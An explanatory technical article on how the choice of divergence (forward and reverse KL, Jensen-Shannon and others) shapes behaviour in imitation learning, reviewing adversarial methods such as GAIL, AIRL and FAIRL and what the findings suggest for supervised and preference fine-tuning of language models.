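# Divergence Choice in Imitation Learning and Its Lessons for Fine-Tuning Language Models

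## Background: language models as imitators, and how divergences compare distributions

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it, with no reward signal for success or failure. The method has long been used in robotics to train cars and robot arms to reproduce what a human operator did. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, get most of their training in a closely related way, by learning to predict text that people or other models wrote. Researchers in imitation learning have compared many measures of how far a learner is from its expert, and the choice of measure affects what the learner does when it cannot copy the expert perfectly. Developers who fine-tune language models make a similar choice. Whether the older findings predict how tuned language models behave depends on how well the two settings correspond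 and on what the measures penalise.

### Text as a sequence of actions

Imitation learning uses the vocabulary of the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. At each step, a system is in some state and takes an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions. The expert supplies trajectories, and the learner is the policy in training. Every policy produces a distribution over trajectories. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) expresses this distribution as the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state,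 or each state-action pair, when it acts on its own.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe how text fits this scheme. The starting state is the prompt. An action is the choice of one token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the transition appends the new token. The trajectory is the finished response, which ends when the model picks a special end marker. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a model that starts from "The color of the sky", picks "is", and then picks "blue" from the new state "The color of the sky is".

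One feature of this mapping has no counterpart in robotics. A robot finds out where an action leads only by acting, on hardware or in a simulator, whereas the transition rule for text is known, deterministic and free to run. Sun concludes that developers can always let the learner generate its own trajectories, even when no human is available to judge them. What stays scarce is the expert's opinion of the states the learner reaches. (The convenience also shrinks when a user or a software tool writes part of the text, because then the next state no longer depends on the model alone.)

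*CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilising reinforcement learning for language models, presents both the token-level MDP and a coarser response-level one, in which the prompt is the only state, the entire response is a single action, and the episode ends after one step. Both describe the same model, but the response-level version has no intermediate states, so it cannot represent how an early wrong token leads to worse ones later. Rafailov and colleagues point out that standard preference tuning combines the two, applying the reward to the whole response but optimising token by token.

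### Three kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model further on prompts paired with good responses, raising the probability of each response token given the prompt and the response's earlier tokens. In imitation learning, this is called behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of the expert's actions in the states the expert visits. The expert can be a human or another model. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI's InstructGPT was fine-tuned on about 10,000 mostly human-written examples, and the later open model Tülu 3 on about a million, most of them generated by other models.

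Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing two responses to a prompt and marking the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its responses receive a high predicted reward. They usually subtract a divergence penalty, β·KL(π‖π_ref), from that reward. The penalty grows as the policy π departs from a reference model π_ref, typically the SFT model, and β sets the penalty's strength.

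Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against the reference model's.

Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check and distillation from specialised teacher models. Imitation has not become less important, though. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that preference tuning itself includes imitation, because the penalty pulls the policy back toward a model trained with SFT.

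 The same paper, which dates from 2024, describes next-token prediction as the dominant ingredient of pretraining and SFT alike.

### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Let P be the target distribution, the one to imitate, and Q the learner's. An f-divergence averages a function of their ratio over the learner's distribution:

D_f(P‖Q) = Σₓ Q(x) · f( P(x)/Q(x) )

Here f, the generator, is a convex function with f(1) = 0. When Q is positive wherever P is, the ratio P/Q averages to 1 under Q, so by convexity the divergence is at least f(1) = 0. It equals zero when the distributions match and, if f is strictly convex at 1, only when they match.

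The plain formula fails where one distribution is zero and the other is not. *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) gives the general version, which sums over the outcomes that both distributions allow and adds two terms. The first is the learner's probability on outcomes impossible under the target, multiplied by f(0). The second is the target's probability on outcomes impossible under the learner, multiplied by the limit of f(u)/u as u grows without bound. An infinite entry below means that any nonzero probability on the corresponding outcomes makes the whole divergence infinite.

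| Divergence | Generator f(t), with t = P/Q | Charge where only the learner has probability | Charge where only the target has probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(P‖Q) | t log t | 0 | infinite |
| Reverse KL, KL(Q‖P) | −log t | infinite | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½[t log t − (1 + t) log((1 + t)/2)] | ½ log 2 | ½ log 2 |
| Total variation | ½∣t − 1∣ | ½ | ½ |
| Chi-squared, χ²(P‖Q) | (t − 1)² | 1 | infinite |

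Conventions vary between papers. Sason and Verdú leave out the factor of ½ in Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) puts the learner's distribution first in the divergence. This swaps the two KL generators but doesn't change what "forward" and "reverse" mean.

A standard language model gives every token nonzero probability, so exact zeros cannot make its forward KL from a target infinite, though it can become very large. But a target can give some texts zero probability. Go and colleagues, for example, consider a pretrained model's distribution restricted to texts without curse words. Any standard model gives texts with curse words some probability, so its reverse KL to that target is infinite, while Jensen-Shannon and total variation remain finite.

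### Mode covering and mode seeking

If the learner can match the target exactly, every divergence in the table has the same minimiser. Go and colleagues argue that the choice matters when no available setting of the learner reproduces the target, because different divergences can then have different minimisers. They also note that some divergences may make it easier for gradient descent to find a good solution, so the choice can matter even when the minimiser is the same.

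Ke and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a racing driver who steers around an obstacle, sometimes left and sometimes right. Their learner can only produce a bell-shaped distribution of steering angles with a fixed width. Behaviour cloning minimises forward KL, which centres the distribution between the two routes, so the learner drives into the obstacle. The learner chooses one side if it minimises reverse KL instead.

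The two divergences behave differently because they average over different distributions. Forward KL averages log(P/Q) over what the target does, so it becomes large when the learner gives little probability to something the target does often. Probability the learner places elsewhere increases forward KL only by leaving less for the target's own choices. This produces mode covering, in which the learner spreads over all of the target's peaks, or modes. Reverse KL averages log(Q/P) over what the learner does, so it becomes large when the learner often does something rare under the target. Omitting a peak adds no separate penalty. This produces mode seeking, in which the learner concentrates on some of the peaks.

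A target with three outcomes makes the trade concrete. Suppose a prompt has two good responses, each with target probability 0.495, and a bad one with probability 0.01, so the target is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). Learner A is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01): almost always the same good response. Learner B is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4): both good responses equally often, and the bad one 40% of the time. With natural logarithms, which give KL in units called nats, the divergences are:

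| Divergence | Learner A | Learner B | Smaller for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.593 | 0.459 | B |
| Reverse KL | 0.630 | 1.175 | A |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.191 | 0.143 | B |
| Total variation | 0.485 | 0.390 | B |
| Chi-squared | 23.76 | 0.634 | B |

Nearly all of A's forward KL comes from the good response it rarely gives, which contributes 0.495 × log(0.495/0.01), or 1.93 nats, before a small offset from the response it gives too often. B's reverse KL comes from the bad response, which contributes 0.4 × log(0.4/0.01), or 1.48 nats. Which learner is better depends on the use. A suits someone who needs one safe answer but is nearly useless for seeing the range of good answers.

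Whether reverse KL, the "mode seeking" divergence, favours collapse depends on which learners are available. Changing B to (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) lowers its reverse KL to 0.144, far below A's 0.630, so the learner that keeps both good responses now wins under reverse KL as well. Ke and colleagues saw the same dependence in a toy problem with three actions, two of which the expert chose equally often. They computed the exact divergence for every candidate policy. Reverse KL was usually lowest for a policy that kept to one of the expert's actions, but not when the policies were very noisy. Jensen-Shannon fell between the two KLs, and they think it can produce either behaviour depending on the task.

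### The direction of KL over whole responses

A response has many tokens, and KL splits neatly across them. Write p for the target policy, π for the learner, and s_t for the prompt plus the tokens before position t. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio p/π is a sum over tokens. (In a general MDP the transition probabilities appear in both p and π and cancel.) Averaging that sum gives the chain rule:

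KL(p‖π) = Σ_t E over s_t from p of [ KL( p(·|s_t) ‖ π(·|s_t) ) ]

KL(π‖p) = Σ_t E over s_t from π of [ KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ p(·|s_t) ) ]

The forward direction is a sum of per-token forward KLs in states the target reaches. The reverse direction is a sum of per-token reverse KLs in states the learner reaches. Choosing a direction for whole responses therefore determines both how errors are weighted at each token and whether they are measured on the target's partial texts or the learner's.

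Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the target writes "Lyon" once in ten thousand tries and the learner writes it once in a hundred. Forward KL gives whatever the learner writes after "Lyon" a weight of 0.0001, while reverse KL gives it a weight of 0.01. A learner can therefore have a low forward KL even if it produces nonsense after its own mistake. This makes room for compounding error, in which total error grows with length as early mistakes lead to states absent from training.

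The forward sum is the SFT loss, apart from a constant that the learner cannot affect. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, likewise list behaviour cloning as a forward KL between action distributions, averaged over only the expert's states. Sun shows that, for text, forward KL between occupancy measures gives the same loss with more weight on early tokens. So for language models, switching from matching responses to matching visited states changes little if the KL stays forward.

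Part of SFT's appeal is that it needs only samples from the target. The blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) includes a proof that forward KL is the only f-divergence whose gradient can be estimated from these samples without knowing the target's probabilities. For the unknown ratio t to drop out of the gradient, f(t)/t − f′(t) must be constant, and the convex solution is t log t, up to scaling and terms that leave the gradient unchanged. Reverse KL needs samples from the learner and a way to score them under the target. A teacher model can supply those scores directly, while adversarial training estimates the ratio with a classifier.

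Direction and sample source can still be chosen separately. Go and colleagues minimise forward KL using the learner's samples, weighting each text by p/π to correct for its source. Per-token forward KL can also be applied to partial texts that the learner wrote, though this objective matches neither line of the chain rule. Comparing forward and reverse KL on whole responses, with samples drawn in the usual way, changes both the penalty and the training states, so if reverse KL does better, you cannot tell from the result alone which change was responsible.

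### Two distances called reverse KL

RLHF papers use "reverse KL" for two different quantities. One is the penalty KL(π‖π_ref), which measures how far the learner is from the model it started as. The other is KL(π‖p*), which measures how far it is from a target distribution p* that weights the reference model's responses more heavily the higher their reward. Maximising reward minus the penalty is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖p*). *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* includes both quantities in a single derivation.

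The penalty and the distance to p* behave differently during training. At the start the learner is the reference model, so the penalty is zero, while the distance to p* is positive unless the reward is the same for every response the model can give. As tuning succeeds, the distance to p* shrinks and the penalty grows. The statement "reverse KL is mode seeking" is about the distance to a target. Taken alone, the penalty is smallest when the learner has not moved from the reference model, so applying the statement to the penalty can wrongly suggest that the penalty drives the learner onto a few responses.

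### What "off-distribution" can mean

People use "off-distribution" for at least three situations in language models, and evidence about one of them can easily pass for evidence about another.

Unfamiliar prompts are starting states missing from the tuning data, such as a legal question put to a model tuned on cooking advice. Neither direction of KL directly constrains the model's behaviour on them, because both sums in the chain rule start from a prompt and training averages these sums only over prompts in the data. Behaviour on unfamiliar prompts therefore depends on how the network generalises.

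Even on an ordinary prompt, a language model can generate a partial text unlike any in its training responses. This happens because the model trains on reference histories but then has to continue from its own, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) describes a case in search systems that gather evidence over several steps. A wrong passage stays in the query for every later step, so it matters whether the training states come from reference histories or from the system's own searches.

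Responses absent from the data are complete answers that appear in neither the demonstrations nor the preference pairs. The concerns are how much probability tuning gives them and whether a reward model can score them sensibly. These responses overlap with unfamiliar partial texts, since an absent response must depart from the recorded ones at some token, and everything after that token is also new. But the question about partial texts is how the model continues from them, while the question about absent responses is how likely the model is to produce them at all.

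## How adversarial imitation learning minimises a chosen divergence

Unlike behaviour cloning, methods that minimise other divergences generally need the ratio of the expert's probability to the learner's. In a robot task, developers can calculate neither probability. They have only recordings of the expert. They know the learner's action probabilities, but how often it reaches each state also depends on the environment's unknown transition rule. Counting visits in trial runs doesn't help when states are continuous readings such as joint angles, because the same reading almost never occurs twice.

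Whole trajectories are even harder to compare because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with length, so Ke and colleagues compare occupancy measures instead. They prove that the divergence between occupancy measures is never larger than the divergence between trajectories. Below, P(s,a) is the expert's occupancy measure, Q(s,a) is the learner's, u is the ratio P/Q, and h is log u. h is positive when the learner visits a state-action pair less often than the expert does, and negative when it visits the pair more often.

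### A lower bound that needs only samples

The method rests on the convex conjugate of the generator f:

f*(t) = sup over u of [ t·u − f(u) ]

The line t·u − f*(t) is the highest line of slope t that stays on or below the curve f(u). So f(u) ≥ t·u − f*(t) for every u and every t. Now pick a slope T(s,a) for each state-action pair, set u = P/Q and average over the learner's distribution. In the first term Q cancels, which leaves

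D_f(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[ T(s,a) ] − E_Q[ f*(T(s,a)) ]

The right-hand side contains one average over expert samples and one over learner samples, but no ratio. A neural network called the discriminator supplies T, and training it to raise the right-hand side tightens the bound. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) showed that any f-divergence can train a generative network in this way. Generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a classifier, are a special case.

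At each pair, P·T − Q·f*(T) is largest when the derivative of f* at T equals P/Q. The derivatives of f and f* are inverses of each other, so the best discriminator is T = f′(P/Q), and the bound equals the divergence for this T.

Suppose there is one state and two actions, which the expert chooses with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and the learner with 0.5 each. For forward KL, f′(u) = 1 + log u and f*(t) = exp(t − 1). The best discriminator outputs 1.470 for the first action and 0.084 for the second. With these outputs, the bound equals the exact divergence, 0.193 nats. A cruder discriminator that outputs 1.2 and 0.5 gives a bound of 0.146, and one that outputs 1 for both actions gives a bound of 0.

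### The training loop

Ke and colleagues call their version f-VIM, for variational imitation. After collecting the expert's recordings and initialising both networks, it repeats three steps:

1. Run the current learner and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise the bound on the expert's pairs and the learner's.
3. Hold the discriminator fixed, pay the learner a reward of f*(T(s,a)) at each pair, and improve the policy by reinforcement learning.

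The policy affects the bound only through −E_Q[f*(T)], so raising the average reward lowers the bound. Reinforcement learning also credits an action with rewards later in the trajectory, so the learner gains from reaching states the expert visits, something behaviour cloning doesn't reward.

With the best discriminator, the reward depends only on the ratio u. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, write this reward as f*(f′(u)), which equals u·f′(u) − f(u). Increasing the learner's probability on one pair changes the divergence at a rate of exactly minus the reward, so a small policy step that increases the average reward also reduces the divergence. The reward never falls as u rises, because its slope is u·f″(u) and f is convex. Conversely, any smooth reward r that rises with u corresponds to an f-divergence, the one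 with f″(u) = r′(u)/u.

### The methods and their rewards

Many implementations train an ordinary classifier instead of maximising the bound for their own f. Let D be the classifier's probability that a pair came from the expert. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of expert and learner samples, its best output is D = P/(P + Q), so log D − log(1 − D) equals log(P/Q), which is h. Changing the divergence then only requires changing the formula that turns h into a reward.

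*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) describes the original method, GAIL, as minimising Jensen-Shannon divergence between occupancy measures, with an optional bonus for randomness in the policy. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), uses h itself as the reward, which Ghasemipour and colleagues showed minimises reverse KL. Their general method, f-MAX, lets the user choose f, much as f-VIM does, and they proposed a separate method, FAIRL, for forward KL.

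| h | AIRL: h | GAIL: log(1 + eʰ) | GAIL variant: log D | Forward KL from the bound: eʰ | FAIRL: −h·eʰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| −2 | −2 | 0.13 | −2.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.31 | −1.31 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.31 | −0.31 | 2.72 | −2.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.13 | −0.13 | 7.39 | −14.78 |

AIRL's reward discourages over-visiting as strongly as it encourages visits to neglected state-action pairs. GAIL's reward is nearly flat where the learner over-visits heavily, so it mainly encourages visits to neglected pairs. The log D variant is nearly flat where the learner heavily neglects pairs, so it mainly discourages over-visiting.

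Published accounts of GAIL disagree about what its reward encourages because they plot different formulas for it. Ghasemipour and colleagues plot log D and conclude that GAIL only discourages over-visiting. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, plot log(1 + eʰ) and conclude that it only encourages visits to under-represented pairs. In the original GAIL, the classifier outputs high values for the learner's samples and the reward is minus the log of that output, which is log(1 + eʰ) in the notation used here. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) describes the classifier and reward in the same way.

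Adding a constant to the reward does not change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length. But if the learner can end an episode early, mostly negative rewards encourage it to do so. Chirra and colleagues think this explains why AIRL and the log D variant did poorly on a set of small arcade games.

FAIRL's reward, −h·eʰ, can move the learner away from the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose it because its average over the learner's own visits equals minus the forward KL. They rejected eʰ because its average is always 1, which seems to leave nothing to improve. Both averages are correct if the ratio is recalculated for every candidate policy, but the training loop holds the discriminator fixed while the policy changes. Under a fixed discriminator, eʰ gives the correct direction for forward KL, and Ke and colleagues use it in their forward-KL version. FAIRL's reward falls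 as h rises above −1, so it isn't the fixed reward for any f-divergence. In the two-action example, it is −0.75 for the action the learner underuses and +0.37 for the one it overuses, so a policy step moves the learner further from the expert.

Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret the curve as making the learner cover the expert's distribution from the outside inwards. This interpretation has some support, because below h = −1 the reward does rise as the learner approaches the expert. That may be why FAIRL imitated well in their experiments. But its results are weaker evidence about forward KL than one would expect from a method labelled as forward KL.

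Two later methods search for the shape of f. *f-GAIL*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), trains a network for f* alongside the discriminator to find the f-divergence that currently separates expert and learner most. The network's structure keeps f* convex, and a shift after each update keeps the minimum of f*(t) − t at zero, which is equivalent to f(1) = 0. Neither constraint fixes the scale of f. Multiplying f by ten multiplies the divergence by ten, so something else, such as the limited number of training steps, has to stop the search from increasing the divergence just by scaling up f.

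Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose 200 reward formulas and kept those whose trained policies ended closest to the expert. The best was ½·sigmoid(h)·(tanh(h) + 1), which stays between 0 and 1. At h = −2, a level they associate with near-random behaviour, its reward is less than 1% of its value at h = 0, whereas GAIL's is 18% of its own value there. Because the formula always increases with h, the converse above gives a corresponding f-divergence, although they say no valid one exists. They chose the formula because it trained well, not for what that divergence penalises, and they attribute its success to a bounded, less noisy signal. So when one adversarial method beats another, the reason may not be a better divergence.

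### What the samples cannot establish

The loop minimises an estimate that can be well below the real divergence. If the discriminator is weak, the learner can lower the estimate by finding behaviour that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the expert's. Ke and colleagues compared estimated and exact divergences in problems small enough to enumerate. For forward KL and Jensen-Shannon, the policies that looked best often had estimates much lower than their true divergences. On small datasets, the estimate can also be too high, because a flexible discriminator can memorise the expert's recordings and separate them from the learner's data for reasons unrelated to behaviour.

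Reverse KL adds another difficulty because its best discriminator, −Q/P, has no lower limit. If the learner visits a pair 1,000 times as often as the expert, the discriminator must output −1,000 there, compared with −6.2 for Jensen-Shannon and −0.5 for total variation. Ke and colleagues warn that learning such a function may take exponentially many samples. A classifier avoids the extreme outputs by estimating h, but it still has to estimate a ratio where expert data are scarcest. Ghasemipour and colleagues clip h to between −10 and 10, so the penalty under AIRL for a pair the expert would never visit is at most 10.

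No finite set of recordings can show which pairs those are. Suppose an action is missing from 300 independent expert samples. An action with probability 0.01 would be missing about 5% of the time, so the data roughly rule out anything more common but provide little evidence about anything rarer. If the learner takes the action 10% of the time, its contribution to reverse KL is 0.23 nats if the expert's probability is 0.01, 1.15 nats if it is one in a million, and infinite if it is zero. Ke and colleagues conclude that no finite upper bound is available without further assumptions.

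### Adding noise to both sides

One remedy is to add the same Gaussian noise to the expert's and the learner's samples. Zhang, Bird and colleagues (2019), in *Variational f-divergence Minimization*, use the resulting "spread" divergence to compare distributions that would otherwise not overlap. The noise gives both distributions some density everywhere, which removes the infinities caused by mismatched support. The divergence is still zero only if the original distributions are equal, because Gaussian smoothing can be mathematically undone (*A Discrete-Time Variational Objective for Degenerate Diffusion and Equivalence to Flow Matching*, 2026).

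If an expert always outputs 0 and a learner always outputs 1, the KL divergence between them is infinite in both directions. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to both outputs makes it 1/(2σ²), which is 2 nats at σ = 0.5 but only 0.02 at σ = 5. *Spread Divergence* (2018) warns that noise never increases an f-divergence and that too much makes the distributions hard to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues reduced the noise from 1.0 to 0.1 while training on a target with seven separate peaks. The wide noise at the start let the model detect distant peaks, and the model was flexible enough to cover all seven even under reverse KL.

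Using noise also means assuming that outputs close to the expert's are nearly as good, which is often reasonable for a steering angle. Tokens have no natural distance between them, so Gaussian noise can't be applied directly to text. Noise doesn't show whether the expert would ever take an action missing from the recordings, either.

### Avoiding the minimax game

In the adversarial loop, one network pushes the estimate up while the other pushes it down, and the reward is reliable only near the policy that produced the latest samples. A large policy step can leave the learner optimising an outdated reward. Arenz and Neumann replace this contest with an upper bound on reverse KL. At the level of trajectories it reads

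KL(Q_new‖P) ≤ E over Q_new of [ −h_old ] + KL(new trajectories‖old trajectories)

A classifier estimates h_old from the old policy's samples. The policy update then minimises the whole right-hand side, including a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The two sides are equal when the policy has not moved, so if h_old is accurate, any new policy that lowers the right-hand side also lowers the true reverse KL, however large the step.

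Arenz and Neumann argue that AIRL is already a method of this kind, because its discriminator includes the policy's own log probability. But their step-by-step objective averages the penalty over time steps, while the trajectory bound requires the sum. The average is never larger than the KL between the old and new occupancy measures, so it is too weak to guarantee improvement in tasks with many steps.

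In practice, their approach did tolerate large updates. They compared an offline version, which learns without running the policy, with ValueDice, an earlier offline method that still solves a minimax problem. On one simulated running task, their method worked best with 10,000 policy steps between discriminator updates, and ValueDice worked best with one. Their method still needs an accurate ratio, and Chirra and colleagues say that non-adversarial methods have a mixed record and that adversarial ones often do as well or better.

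## Direction of the KL or matching of visited states: what the control experiments showed

Adversarial methods such as GAIL and AIRL often imitate well from a handful of demonstrations, where behaviour cloning fails. Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed two explanations. The first is mode seeking. AIRL minimises reverse KL, while cloning minimises forward KL, so an AIRL learner that can't copy everything may copy one good behaviour well. The second is state matching. Adversarial methods compare the states the learner visits with those the expert visits, whereas cloning compares only actions, and in many tasks the reward depends more on the state than on the action.

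Language model developers should change the loss if mode seeking is the explanation, but should change which partial texts the model trains on if the explanation is state matching.

### Experts with two good options

The best evidence for mode seeking comes from Ke and colleagues, who argue that a learner often needs only one of the expert's ways of doing a task. Their example is a racing driver who passes an obstacle on either side. They tested the argument on two problems small enough to check every policy.

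The first has one state and three actions. The expert chooses a and b half the time each and never chooses c. The learner must be one of three policies: A always chooses a, B always chooses b, and M chooses a, b and c with probabilities ε, ε and 1 − 2ε. In the main experiment ε was 0.28, so M chose the action the expert never takes 44% of the time. The exact divergences, in nats, are:

| Divergence | A (or B) | M at ε = 0.28 | Chosen policy |
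|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.58 | M |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | infinite | A or B |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.216 | 0.184 | M |

Jensen-Shannon divergence is only slightly lower for M than for A or B, and once ε drops below 0.25 it is higher. Forward KL is always lower for M. Even at ε = 0.01, where M chooses c 98% of the time, its forward KL is 3.9 nats, while A's is infinite because A never chooses b. Reverse KL is lower for A and B until ε is close to ½, where M is nearly identical to the expert.

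The second problem is a 3×3 grid with a start, a goal and an undesirable centre square. The expert's demonstrations again had more than one mode, and random noise disturbed both the learner's actions and its movements. Reverse KL selected a policy that kept to one of the expert's modes. Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon both selected a policy that interpolated between the modes, which Ke and colleagues class as unsafe. They got the same pattern when they trained policies with their adversarial method instead of checking every candidate.

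These results depend on learners that cannot copy the expert, so they show which error results from minimizing each divergence when some error is unavoidable. They don't show that this difference explains why adversarial methods succeed on larger tasks.

Ke and colleagues also ran larger tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Reverse KL reached a higher final score than Jensen-Shannon on three of the six tasks (Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah) and a similar one on the other three. But the demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, each with a single way of doing the task, so there was no second mode to drop. Both methods also tended to get stuck, so the researchers mixed in the task's true reward, with a weight of 20%, to make them converge reliably. This meant the learners were partly learning from success at the task, which pure imitation does not allow. Reverse KL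 may simply have given a more useful training signal.

### Forward KL with state matching

Ghasemipour and colleagues tried to separate the explanations with FAIRL, their adversarial method intended to minimise forward KL between occupancy measures. FAIRL uses the same direction of KL as cloning but compares visited states, as AIRL does. If the direction explained cloning's poor performance, FAIRL should do about as badly.

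On each of four MuJoCo running and hopping tasks, each method learned from 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations by a trained expert. The demonstrations included only every twentieth state-action pair, so a 1,000-step demonstration supplied 50 pairs. Each method ran with three random seeds. For each run, the version of the policy with the best average return on 10 test episodes was scored on 50 more. The scores below are for policies that take their most likely action instead of sampling one.

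| Task | Cloning, 4 demos | AIRL, 4 demos | FAIRL, 4 demos | Cloning, 32 demos | AIRL, 32 demos | FAIRL, 32 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8043 | 7924 | 872 | 8347 | 8302 |
| Ant | 82 | 6024 | 6607 | 147 | 5984 | 6365 |
| Walker | 1804 | 3979 | 4297 | 726 | 4433 | 4807 |
| Hopper | 1435 | 3393 | 3379 | 2253 | 3425 | 3428 |

FAIRL did about as well as AIRL, and both did far better than behavioural cloning. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that matching the expert's visited states, rather than the direction of the KL, produced most of the gain. They left the mode-seeking hypothesis undecided, because testing it properly would need experts with several distinct behaviours.

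The small differences between AIRL and FAIRL are weak evidence about the effect of KL direction. The researchers tuned the two methods on separate grids, with reward scales of 2 to 16 for AIRL and 64 to 256 for FAIRL, and report that either can beat the other with enough tuning. Sampling actions also lowered AIRL's score more. On Hopper with 32 demonstrations, it fell from 3425 to 2524, while FAIRL's stayed at about 3415. The reward scale may explain this gap, because the reinforcement learning algorithm used for both methods adds a bonus for random actions, and the reward scale determines how much that bonus counts. KL direction alone might have given AIRL the narrower policy, since it is the mode-seeking method.

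A larger problem with using FAIRL as the control is that its reward doesn't give the correct direction for forward KL while the discriminator is fixed, as the previous section showed. FAIRL's success shows that a method can imitate well without AIRL's reward, but doesn't establish that it minimised forward KL.

The two groups also classify Jensen-Shannon differently. Ghasemipour and colleagues group it with reverse KL as more mode seeking than forward KL, so GAIL's advantage over cloning fits the mode-seeking explanation. Ke and colleagues call it mode covering in their introduction, which would make the same advantage evidence against that explanation, but they later say Jensen-Shannon can be either. The three-action problem supports the later statement, since a small change in ε switches the Jensen-Shannon solution between mode covering and mode seeking.

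### What cloning's objective already includes

Matching actions and matching states are less distinct than they sound, because cloning already minimises forward KL over whole trajectories. At each step, cloning minimises A, the forward KL between the expert's and learner's action distributions, averaged over the expert's states. Over T steps, the forward KL between their trajectories is T·A.

The forward KL between state-action occupancy measures is S + A, where S is the forward KL between the distributions of visited states. This is the objective FAIRL is meant to minimise. Since a divergence between occupancy measures is never larger than the one between trajectories,

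S + A ≤ T·A, and therefore S ≤ (T − 1)·A

If cloning drove A to zero, the learner would visit the same states as the expert. But a small loss bounds S only loosely. Over 1,000 steps, a loss of 0.01 nats per step allows S to be as large as 9.99 nats. Adding S to the objective can therefore matter whenever the learner is imperfect.

Finite data weaken the guarantee further. The inequality uses the loss averaged over everything the expert does, but cloning measures it only on the recorded pairs. With 200 pairs, a flexible network can fit the recordings almost perfectly and still choose badly in states that the expert visits but the recordings omit. An adversarial learner has the same recordings, but it also acts in the environment, often for millions of steps, and learns which actions lead back to states like the expert's. FAIRL differs from cloning in both its objective and its use of the environment,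 so comparing the two can't show which difference helped.

In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when a method keeps its objective but has no rollouts. ValueDice minimises reverse KL between occupancy measures, and its offline version uses only the expert's recordings. The objective is then evaluated only on states from those recordings, so the learner gets no training signal for what to do elsewhere. For a simplified version with finitely many states and no weight on future steps, they proved that cloning's solution is also optimal for ValueDice. When the objective is instead the sum of absolute differences between occupancy measures, they proved that cloning's solution is the only optimum, given one expert trajectory and a fixed number of steps. They expect something similar for other offline adversarial methods but did not prove it.

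The experiments by Li and colleagues support the same conclusion. ValueDice had beaten cloning offline on MuJoCo tasks, but when they added weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, cloning trained on a single complete trajectory also nearly matched the expert. They attribute much of cloning's earlier failure to overfitting. They also note that these tasks are unusually easy for cloning because their transitions are deterministic and their starting states vary little. Text generation also has deterministic transitions when no user or tool intervenes, but its starting states, the prompts, vary enormously.

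This casts doubt on the size of the gap that Ghasemipour and colleagues measured. Their cloning network computed both the average action and its spread from the same hidden layers, and Li and colleagues found that this badly hurt cloning. The cloning scores also look odd. On Walker, they averaged 1804 with 4 demonstrations and 726 with 32, although the first figure varied widely between seeds. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since one used complete trajectories and the other kept one pair in twenty. Still, part of the difference between −62 and 8043 on HalfCheetah may come from a weak baseline.

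The same experiments also separate the effect of rollouts from that of adversarial training. DAgger, in which the expert labels states the learner reaches, uses rollouts without adversarial training. It minimises a forward KL between actions, with no separate term for matching states, and scored 8418 on HalfCheetah and 6978 on Ant. But it received far more help from the expert, with 8,000 newly labelled states in each of 200 rounds, compared with at most about 1,600 recorded pairs for the other methods.

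### Changing only the divergence

A cleaner comparison would keep the training procedure and change only the divergence. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, came close to this. Their method learns a reward function that depends only on the state. It repeatedly trains a policy on the current reward, estimates the ratio u of the expert's to the learner's state probabilities, and adjusts the reward to reduce the chosen divergence. The gradient is

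∇D_f = (1/αT) · Cov over learner trajectories of [ Σ_t g(u_t), Σ_t ∇r(s_t) ], with g(u) = f(u) − u·f′(u)

Here r is the learned reward, and α sets the weight on randomness in the policy. Switching between divergences changes only the function g, which is −u for forward KL, 1 − log u for reverse KL and −log(1 + u) for Jensen-Shannon. In all three cases g decreases with u, so each update raises the reward along trajectories whose states the learner visits too rarely.

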